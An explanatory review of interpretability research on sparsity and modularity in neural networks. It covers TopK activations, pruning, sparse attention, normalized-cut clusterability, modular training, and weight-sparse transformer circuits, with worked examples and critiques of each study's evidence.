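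The sparse model scored much higher on automated interpretability than a dense model with equal loss (0.866 against 0.605). The researchers also inspected 20 random units themselves and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They did not inspect a dense model's units in the same way.

To find out what sparsity costs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K. This formula fitted the results well:

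loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of units per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 percent, but making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models could be very sparse without performing worse.

The figure of 2.3 compares one sparse model with another. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense model of equal loss, which had 1,024. To explain a single prediction, a person has to consider at most 40 active units for each token, but understanding the whole network means examining about 41,000 units instead of about 5,000. The formula also comes from small models that all shared one random seed.

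Another experiment shows why dense models are hard to understand. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one sparse layer of 8,192. About 150 sparse units accounted for 80 percent of what a typical dense unit represented. One dense unit combined body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time. This result, from a model of real language rather than a toy model, supports superposition as an explanation for polysemantic units. But the dense units came from deliberately compressing a sparse layer, so they may differ from those that ordinary training produces.

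Strong sparsity can also leave some units permanently inactive, or "dead". With K at 8, 3.5 percent of units were dead in the main model and 22.9 percent in a model twice as wide. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, found higher rates when they attached sparse autoencoders to networks that reconstruct simple images. Cutting the active entries from 500 to 50, out of 8,192, left 34 percent of entries dead on one dataset and 63 percent on another.

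Roy and colleagues call this a collapse of interpretability, which seems too strong. The images varied in only five or six ways, so the networks may not have needed most of the entries, and a dead entry can't mislead a reader. The result is better evidence that extreme sparsity wastes capacity than that it makes networks harder to understand.

### Removing weights

Pruning makes the weights sparse instead. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether it makes individual units easier to interpret, using a method called network dissection. This method needs images in which people have labeled each region with concepts such as colors, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 percent, then compares them with the regions for each concept:

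overlap = area in both / area in either

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.05, which is a low bar. If a unit's regions and the regions labeled "dog" each cover 100 pixels and share only 10, the overlap is 10/190, or 0.053, and the unit passes.

Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 in rounds. In each round, they removed 20 percent of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and trained the network again. After eight rounds, only 16.8 percent of the weights remained, but the network was as accurate as before. The number of interpretable units among the 2,048 they examined had not changed. With further pruning, both accuracy and the number of interpretable units declined. Three networks with different starting weights gave the same result.

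After the researchers removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept. The weights the network didn't need apparently had little effect on what its units responded to. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, cite a study of GoogLeNet that also found no significant relation between pruning and the interpretability of units.

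Studies of heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the network's answer, are slightly more favorable. In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) gave online workers 37,500 tasks with heat maps from versions of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Removing half of the weights improved the workers' results, but heavier pruning made them worse. Removing half also made the network more accurate, which may be why the heat maps were better. In some tasks, workers judged how plausible the heat maps looked by choosing which of two seemed more reasonable.

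Instead of using workers, Cassano and colleagues measured how much of each heat map fell on the labeled object. In two versions of ResNet, light pruning (about 15 and 26 percent of weights removed) improved both this overlap and accuracy. No amount of pruning improved both in a vision transformer. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) similarly reports that moderate pruning of a small ResNet made its heat maps more concentrated and more faithful to the model. The overlap measure also has a flaw, because if a classifier relies on the background, an accurate heat map should fall outside the object. These results suggest that light pruning may help a little in some networks, but they don't support the idea that removing most of a trained network's weights makes it much easier to understand.

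### Sparse attention

An attention layer computes, for each position in a text, a weighted average of information from other positions. The usual softmax function gives every available position some weight. Alternatives such as sparsemax can give most positions a weight of exactly zero. Even if only three words have nonzero weights, the model did not necessarily base its answer on those three words.

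Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on three text-classification datasets in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. Attention usually averages internal vectors rather than the words themselves, and each vector already contains information from many words. The researchers measured how evenly the words influenced each vector, from 0 (a single word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For movie reviews, the average was 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention in one type of network, and 0.76 and 0.72 respectively in a transformer. So even if sparse attention gave only three vectors nonzero weight, each of them could draw on much of the review.

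As attention became sparser on the movie reviews, its weights also agreed less with other measures of each word's importance. Meister and colleagues' finding that sparser attention spread importance over more words is unreliable, because the correlations they report are negative, which would mean the opposite under their definition of the sparsity setting.

Sparse attention has worked better where it applies directly to pieces of the input. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) used tasks where the researchers knew which piece of the input mattered. Sparsemax improved the rate at which attention picked out the correct piece by more than 10 percent. Meister and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study in which sparse attention made explanations more useful. This may be because a weight on a piece of the input is easier to interpret than a weight on an internal mixture.

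Sparse attention can also make a network's computation easier to trace. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each connection between two positions in trained language models. They then continued training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. A seven-billion-parameter model kept 0.44 percent.

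The researchers then counted how many attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) they needed to explain 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it copied a sequence of letters. The sparse model needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. These counts measure the size of a diagram, and no one tested whether people understood the smaller diagrams better. The problem Meister and colleagues identified also remains, because a single open connection can carry a vector that mixes information from many words.

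### Why sparse activations and sparse weights can give different results

TopK limits how many units can carry information about a token. Allowing only eight per layer creates pressure during training for units to take on specific meanings, provided that the layer has enough units to represent them all. Pruning doesn't create this pressure, because any unit can still be active on any input. A unit with a sixth of its original connections can still combine several concepts, especially if the units that feed into it are already polysemantic. Pruning also added no units to Frankle and Bau's networks, so there was no extra room for each concept to have its own.

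This could also explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found that rarely active units in ordinary image classifiers were no easier to interpret. Training a network under a strict sparsity limit can change what its units respond to, while selecting units that are already rarely active does not.

Sparse weights may be more useful for working out *why* a unit is active. A unit in the Sparse Transformer computes its activation from all 256 numbers in its input, so a reader can learn from the description "loud noises" when the unit is active, but not how the network detects loud noises. If a unit has only five incoming connections, a person can trace each one back, but this helps only if the units at the other end are interpretable.

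Some of the contrast may come from the tests. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write and check free-form descriptions of units, while Frankle and Bau used network dissection, which compares units with a fixed list of visual concepts. Network dissection could miss an improvement if a unit became more specific to a concept not on the list. The timing also differed. TopK restricted its network throughout training, while Frankle and Bau chose which weights to remove from a network already trained without restrictions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train networks with each kind of sparsity to equal loss and give people the same prediction task for both.

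## Measuring modularity in a network's weights, and training for it

Removing weights did little to make single units clearer, but it could still help if the remaining connections divided a network into groups of units that people could study separately. Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for such groups in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) by turning networks into graphs. Each unit becomes a point, and each nonzero weight becomes a line between two points, with a strength equal to the weight's absolute value. The graph leaves out the data and activations, so it can show structural but not functional modularity.

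### The normalized cut

Suppose that units A and D are in one layer, units B and C are in the next, and the lines between them have strengths AB = 4, CD = 4, AC = 1 and BD = 1. The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how much strength crosses the boundaries when someone divides the units into k groups:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the lines that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total strength of the lines attached to each unit, summed over all units in the group, so a line inside the group counts twice.

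The strengths of the lines attached to each unit here add up to 5. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, each group has a volume of 10. Lines AC and BD connect the groups and have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If someone picks a group at random, then picks one of its line ends with probability proportional to the line's strength, the probability that the line leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, or 0.4/2 = 0.2.

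We can rearrange the same weights so that AB = 4, AC = 4, CD = 1 and BD = 1. A's lines then total 8, D's total 2, and B's and C's still total 5 each. The same division now gives 5/13 + 5/7, or about 1.10, and no other division into two groups does better. The probability of leaving a group rises to 0.55. This network doesn't split neatly as the first one did, even though it has the same number of nonzero weights.

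If a few weights are large and most are tiny, a network can have a low n-cut by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In the example, there are six ways to arrange two 4s and two 1s. The best n-cut is 0.4 for two of them and about 1.10 for the other four. The first network's n-cut of 0.4 is below the average of 0.87, but a third of the arrangements have an n-cut that low, so its structure could easily be luck. A layer that connects 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights, so luck is much less likely to explain why a network of that size has a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies.

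Large networks have too many possible divisions to check one by one, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which places strongly connected units near each other in an abstract space and then groups nearby units. They set the number of groups to 12.

### How clusterable ordinary networks are

The main experiments used multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit can connect to every unit in the next layer. Each had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing. The researchers trained some with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. They measured each network before and after pruning 90 percent of its weights. The table gives averages over five networks trained on digits.

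| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, unpruned | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut by more than a point, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks almost as much. Most of its effect therefore came from having fewer weights rather than from which weights remained. Dropout had a clearer effect on how the weights were arranged. In pruned networks, it tripled the gap between the trained network and its shuffled versions. This is surprising, because dropout discourages units from relying on a few other units.

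By contrast, networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights toward zero, were far less clusterable than their shuffled versions. This may be because shuffling a very sparse network disconnects small groups of units from the rest, and these groups score as excellent clusters.

The differences are statistically reliable but small. Dividing by 12, even in the pruned dropout networks a line leads out of its group about 70 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent after shuffling, so nobody could study one group while ignoring the rest. The same team's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". That paper used four groups and compared each network with 320 shuffled versions. On small photographs, only one of ten pruned networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than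 all its shuffled versions, compared with nine of ten trained with dropout. The number of groups also matters. When Filan and colleagues later divided networks into only two, none of their pruned networks was significantly clusterable.

Results for convolutional networks, which scan an image for repeated patterns, were less consistent. A small one was less clusterable than its shuffles after pruning. A larger one was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only when the researchers used both dropout and pruning. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but ResNet-50's n-cut was only slightly lower, at 4.13 compared with 4.19 for its shuffles.

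To find out where the clusters come from, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on random images with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. Networks that memorized a smaller set of 3,000 images had an n-cut of 8.75 after pruning, about the same as networks trained to recognize digits. Clusters therefore seem to form as a network learns, even when it is only memorizing noise. This means a cluster need not correspond to anything a person could name.

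In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. Separate groups of neurons could each read one half for this task. After pruning, these networks scored 0.72 better than their shuffled versions on average, compared with 0.11 for networks that saw the same digit class in both halves and only had to name it. The clusters may partly reflect separate jobs, but the researchers didn't check which cluster handled which half.

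### Finding the weights that do a job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, measured functional modularity by learning which weights a task needs. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9.
3. Train these probabilities on one subtask, repeatedly keeping or removing weights at random according to them. A penalty lowers the probability of any weight the subtask doesn't need.
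4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5. This selection is the mask.
5. Invert the mask, removing exactly those weights, and test whether the network can still do its other subtasks.

The researchers masked weights instead of units because two jobs can pass through the same unit while using different weights.

In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle, which suggests some specialization. In another, a network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. With only the weights selected for the first sum, a feedforward network got 100 percent of the first sums right and 1 percent of the second. With those weights removed, it got 20 percent of the first sums right and 94 percent of the second.

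The network had learned addition twice. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it for both sums, but someone studying this network would have to work out two mechanisms and then discover that they do the same thing. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. A network can therefore have functional modules without being much shorter to explain.

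Masks also have limits as evidence. Researchers can use them to find modules only for tasks they have already named, as in the search for hidden divisions by Saha and colleagues. They can even use a mask to find a subnetwork that performs well inside a random, untrained network. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks.

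Their paper is an early version of the two-module experiment that showed how weakly structure can determine function. It used modules of 100 units and compared three measures of specialization. The first is the share of a digit's mask that falls inside each module, when the mask keeps only 5 percent of the weights. For the second, the researchers passed a module's output through five units and retrained only the final connections to see which digit the module could identify. The third is how similar a module's activity stays when one digit remains the same and the other changes. They converted each into a score:

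specialization = (M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other)

M_own is the module's result for its own digit, and M_other is its result for the other module's digit. A score of 0 means no specialization, and 1 means complete specialization.

All three scores rose as the researchers removed connections between the modules, but at different points. The mask score rose substantially only when fewer than about 11 percent of the possible connections remained. The other two didn't start to rise until fewer than 1 percent remained. Whether a network's modules appear to specialize can therefore depend on the measure, so testers should use more than one.

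The timing of the measurement also matters. In their later version, Béna and Goodman found that specialization changed from moment to moment, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much could pass. They also found that it emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Even a separable task may not be enough. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things. The networks kept mixing these memories unless training penalized the information shared between two groups of units. With the penalty, the groups specialized in function before their connections separated, so anyone who checked only the weights early on would have missed the change.

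Researchers can also cluster units by their behavior instead of by their weights. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, grouped units by their correlations with each input and output. In a network that recognized digits, one cluster responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6, and its activity correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with "7". These correlations give a rough description of the cluster's role, which an n-cut cannot provide. But Watanabe noted that interpretability has no mathematical definition that could be used to choose the best clustering.

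### Rewarding connections inside fixed groups

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, researchers can train for stronger ones. None of the studies below tested whether people understood the resulting networks better.

Filan and colleagues tried changing only the starting weights. They gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then multiplied weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and weights between units with different tags by 0.6. After normal training on digits and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks. They also tried penalizing the n-cut indirectly during training, through the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph. In small pruned networks, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

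Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler objective. They fixed the groups in advance, as equal blocks of neighboring units, and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

loss = prediction error − λC

where λ sets the strength of the reward. For the groups AB and CD in the four-unit example, C is 32/34, or 0.94, in the first network and 17/34, or 0.5, in the rearranged one. With two groups, 0.5 is also what random weights would give. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached only about 0.6 even when a clustering algorithm chose the groups.

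The researchers applied the objective to digit and photograph classifiers, a one-layer transformer that did modular addition, and GPT-2 small. They report no loss of overall performance. The addition model solved its task completely with fully separate groups. The photograph classifier's groups specialized: one could recognize deer by itself, and the network couldn't recognize them without it. GPT-2 needed only one or two of its four groups to predict correctly in most test cases, while a model fine-tuned on the same text without the reward needed three or four in many cases.

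Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size by removing connections that did not contribute to recognizing a given class and counting the remaining parameters. On average, circuits in the ordinary photograph classifier had 61 percent more parameters than those in the modular one. This is weak evidence that modularity itself makes circuits smaller, because splitting a layer into four equal groups with no links between them sets three quarters of its weights to zero, which would tend to shrink any circuit. A comparison with an equally sparse but unclustered network could have separated the effect of modularity from that of sparsity.

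Knowing which classes a group helps recognize also doesn't tell a reader what the group computes. One group in this classifier mainly recognized ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, and the researchers suggest this is because all three have a pointed front. Csordás and colleagues had earlier removed the weights that only airplanes needed from a different network, which then mistook airplanes for birds and ships. They attributed these mistakes to the blue background. Either explanation could be right, but neither team tested its own.

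Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if each concept has to stay within one group, a layer split into groups has exponentially fewer almost-perpendicular directions in which to store concepts. Researchers would therefore have fewer directions to search. But the layer could also store fewer concepts, which might hurt a model that needs many.

### Penalizing long connections

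Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, didn't choose the groups in advance. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and makes long connections expensive, as they are in a brain:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of d × |w|)

Here w is a weight and d is the distance between the two units it connects. If every distance were the same, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. The full version adds a similar penalty on each unit's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs. Training can get stuck with a few long connections, so every 200 steps the method swaps units within a layer when this shortens their connections. A swap moves a unit's weights along with it, so the network's output doesn't change.

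The networks were small enough to draw. One was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and it split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, and three other classification tasks stayed at 100 percent. Performance fell more when the network had to output exact numbers. For one formula, the error rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, but was still small.

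Liu and colleagues judged interpretability by looking at drawings of the networks, which can mislead. The drawings include every weight, but the thinnest lines are invisible, so a network can look sparser than it is. Modules that look separate may also depend on each other. In a network that added numbers modulo 59, three modules ran side by side, and removing any one reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Each module probably supplied only part of the answer. The researchers compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but if each could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still have agreed on it. The details of the modules also changed when the researchers altered the starting weights by about one part in a million, so a description of one trained network may not fit another.

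*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested the method on a digit classifier by searching for circuits that detect closed loops. The search runs the network on a 3, replaces one unit's activation at a time with its value for an 8, and keeps the units whose replacement moves the output most toward the output for the 8. The circuit kept 1.4 percent of the connections with brain-inspired training, 4.5 percent with an L1 penalty alone, and 13.7 percent with neither. The circuit from brain-inspired training also matched the full network's output more closely for loops, but for straight lines its advantage over the L1 circuit was within the margin of error.

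Much of the reduction therefore came from ordinary sparsity. The rest may not come from modularity either, because with the same λ, adding distance makes the penalty stronger overall as well as making it favor short connections. The search was less than 2 percent faster than in the dense network for loops, and swapping increased training memory by about half. Nainani also warns that squeezing a network into fewer units might make each unit polysemantic, in which case a small circuit could be harder to read than a large one.

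### Finding modules in agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses an agent's actions and learns from rewards. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) adapted the connection-length penalty to agents that move around a small grid. In one task, the agent had to find the correct key. In the others, it had to reach a goal in two or three dimensions while avoiding moving obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

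Their penalty on each weight is roughly log(d × |w| + 1). Because of the logarithm, two weights of size 1 cost more than one weight of size 2, which gives the network a stronger reason to concentrate its connections. To find modules without relying on drawings, the researchers used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest Q and doesn't need to know the number of groups. Applied to neural networks, it tends to cut a module apart between layers. They therefore merged neighboring groups whenever this raised the sum of two scores:

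- *Isolation* is the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it. For units A and B in the first four-unit network, it is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67.
- *Correlation alignment* measures how well the groups match a second set of groups, based on which units are active together.

The second score uses the network's behavior, so unlike the n-cut it gives some evidence about function.

Each resulting module controlled movement along one axis. The researchers confirmed this by disabling modules, which they did by replacing all of a module's parameters with a large negative number. This cut up-and-down moves by 95 percent in one agent and forward-and-backward moves by 83 percent in another. The division was less clean with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module still removed 91 percent of up-and-down moves, but disabling the other removed only 42 percent of left-and-right moves.

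These interventions are better evidence than names or drawings, which had proved unreliable for neural module networks. But the tasks made the division easy, because the inputs were coordinates already separated by axis and each action moved the agent along a single axis. An agent that learned from camera images would first have to work out the coordinates, and its modules might not follow the axes.

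When modules first appeared, the networks had 89 to 96.5 percent fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty. The agents' success rate fell by 0.8 percent on the key task, but by 11.4 and 12.5 percent on the two obstacle tasks, which is a large drop for an agent whose job is to avoid collisions.

The most practical result came from the video game Pong, where the network formed only one module. Its sparse wiring showed a strong connection to the opponent's position, because the built-in opponent follows the ball. An agent that depends on this could fail against an opponent who plays differently. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the agent, which then performed only slightly worse. Other researchers had already reported the same flaw, so the team may have known what to look for. The case therefore shows only that the flaw is visible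 in a sparse network.

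## Training networks with few connections and reading their circuits

Pruning removes connections after a network has learned to use them. A network that has to learn with few connections might organize its computation differently, in a way people can follow more easily. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training language models in which most weights are exactly zero. For a few simple tasks, they found circuits small enough to draw in full.

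### Training with few weights

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and predict the next token of Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimizer updates the weights, as in ordinary training.
2. In each table of weights, the method keeps the largest values, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it can keep two and the update leaves 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7.

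The method starts with every weight and steadily reduces the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training but over the first 80 percent for the largest, sparsest models. The sparsest models end up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The optimizer still computes updates for weights that are zero, so a removed connection can return if its update is large enough, unlike in Frankle and Bau's pruned networks, where removal was permanent.

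The models also have mild activation sparsity, with about a quarter of activations nonzero in most parts of the network. Some activation sparsity gave a better balance between performance and circuit size, but too much made it worse. One component, a table that adjusts the prediction using only the current token, stays dense. It stores common pairs of tokens, which are easy to understand, so the sparse weights don't have to store them.

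### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds text or a set, which determines whether "+=" or ".add" should come next.

The researchers describe a circuit as units connected by edges. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel, and each layer reads from the list and adds its results to it. They define a unit as a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge as a nonzero weight between two units.

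They then searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task. The search gives each unit i a number τᵢ and changes its activation xᵢ as follows:

- if τᵢ is above zero, xᵢ stays as it is
- otherwise, xᵢ becomes the unit's average activation over the training text

The search adjusts these numbers to minimize

task error + c × (number of units kept)

where c sets the penalty for each unit. A unit is either in or out, so a small change in τᵢ usually has no effect, and ordinary training would get no signal about which way to move it. The method gets around this by using the slope of a smooth curve in place of the abrupt step.

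The same units stay in the circuit for every token and every example, so the circuit has to work for the whole task, not just one prompt. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. The researchers then count the remaining edges and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

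### How much smaller the circuits are

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. The ratio was about the same at every target loss the researchers tried. They tuned the search separately for each model and task, so the dense model's circuits were not larger just because the search settings suited the sparse one.

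However, counting edges favors sparse models. Suppose ten units in a circuit take input from ten others. In a dense model, they are connected by 100 edges. If each unit in a sparse model takes input from only two of the ten, there are 20 edges, but a reader still has to interpret the same number of units.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer after training and extracted circuits for 100 image classes from both the dense and pruned models, adjusting the circuits so that each set matched its own model's decisions equally well. With 90 percent of the weights removed, the pruned model's circuits had about one-ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but slightly more units (15.8 percent of all units, compared with 15.0 percent).

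Training with sparse weights seems to produce smaller circuits even when size is measured in units instead of edges. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found this advantage on two language tasks, and a weaker, less consistent one on a third. Drori also found that such circuits can misrepresent what the full model does. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organize a computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. This explanation fits the results, but the sparse-training and pruning experiments also differed in the type of model and in how many weights remained. Zhang proposes testing the explanation by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

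Gao and colleagues' choice of units may also have put the dense model at a disadvantage. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, that match verbs to their subjects. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the channels to which each layer writes its output. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues count both neurons and residual channels. Little in a dense model's training encourages each residual channel to have its own meaning, so a circuit made partly of channels may look larger than the underlying computation. The figure of 16 therefore applies to one way of dividing a model into units, and another could give a smaller gap.

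### Sufficient and necessary

A circuit is sufficient for a task if the model can still do the task when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average. The search guarantees this up to the target loss. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they removed a circuit's units and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on the task. This result is useful evidence because a search could find units that can do the task even though the full model relies on others.

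A separate experiment had less success. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their own weight-sparse model to compare with a method that decomposes a dense model's weights. On two of four tasks, removing the sparse model's circuit barely reduced the model's performance or improved it. Their model was much less sparse than the original, with about 68 percent of its weights at zero, and had no activation sparsity. The result doesn't contradict the original finding, but it shows that training with some weight sparsity does not guarantee circuits that pass both tests.

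### The trade-off with performance

Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss. When they instead made a model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per unit.

Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Anyone comparing sparse and dense models should therefore check both how long each one trained and how well it performs.

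### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest example is the circuit that picks the closing quotation mark. It has 12 units and 9 edges, and the researchers' diagram shows all of them.

To follow it, a reader needs to know how an attention head decides what to copy. At each token, the head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token, and gives the most weight to tokens with the largest products. It then adds up the values of those tokens, multiplied by their weights. The circuit uses this mechanism as follows:

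1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Gao and colleagues call it a "quote detector".
2. Another neuron in the same layer is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. This is the "quote type classifier".
3. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so the head gives most of its weight to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string.
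4. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

For example, suppose the query times the key is 6 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for each of nine other tokens. The softmax function weights the tokens in proportion to e⁶ and e⁰, or about 403 and 1, so the quotation mark gets 98 percent of the weight. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98.

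The researchers tested one of their simplifications, that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss across its training text by 0.000026, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

They also checked what the circuit's units do outside the task. The unit that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere, even on ordinary Python code. But they chose this unit as a good example, and they report that some of the circuit's other units respond to more than one thing.

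### A circuit that counts brackets, and how it fails

Another task is to decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging:

1. Three residual channels mark each opening bracket.
2. An attention head in an early layer adds these up in its value. Its queries are close to zero, so it gives every token about the same weight. Its output is therefore the average number of opening brackets per token, which the researchers call the list depth.
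3. A later head turns this average into a yes or no. It uses the list depth as its query and has a fixed alternative, called an attention sink, that takes up its attention when the query is small. Only when the average is high enough does the head write a signal for two closing brackets.

The model counts opening brackets by averaging over tokens, which is unreliable, and the researchers used this to predict two mistakes. Suppose the model closes two lists instead of one when the average is above 0.15. One opening bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1, so it closes one list. Two among ten give 0.2, so it closes two. But two among 20 also give 0.1, so in a long nested list the model would close only one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list would cause the opposite mistake, raising the average to 0.2 and making the model close a second list that was never opened.

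Both predictions were right for the full model as well as the isolated circuit. As the nested lists grew longer, the model's mistakes also closely followed the activation of the list-depth channel. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a convincing diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict where the model would go wrong. But as with the bias that Wong and colleagues found in a comment classifier, no one searched a dense model for the same mistakes, so we don't know how much the sparse weights helped.

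Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is not unique to sparse models. This doesn't show that the dense models use the same circuit, since long lists could be difficult for several reasons.

The circuit is also less tidy than this description suggests. The researchers manually removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. For example, a second attention layer appeared to amplify the list depth. Replacing its output with a multiple of the first layer's output raised the loss on the training text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for removing it, so the simplified description misses about a sixth of that output's effect on the loss. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide superposition, because it lets a researcher treat several units with different roles as one.

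### How far a reader could get without knowing the task

In each example, the researchers started with a task and searched for the units that perform it. A more ambitious goal is to start with the network, follow its connections and discover what it does. To judge how realistic this is, Gao and colleagues counted all the edges that link a circuit's main components to the rest of the model, including those that aren't used for the task.

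| Task | Components in the description | All their edges | The researchers' view of tracing the circuit without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Two neurons and two attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably possible |
| Track whether a variable holds text or a set | Seven attention channels in two heads | 100 | May be difficult |
| Count brackets | Six channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | Probably difficult |

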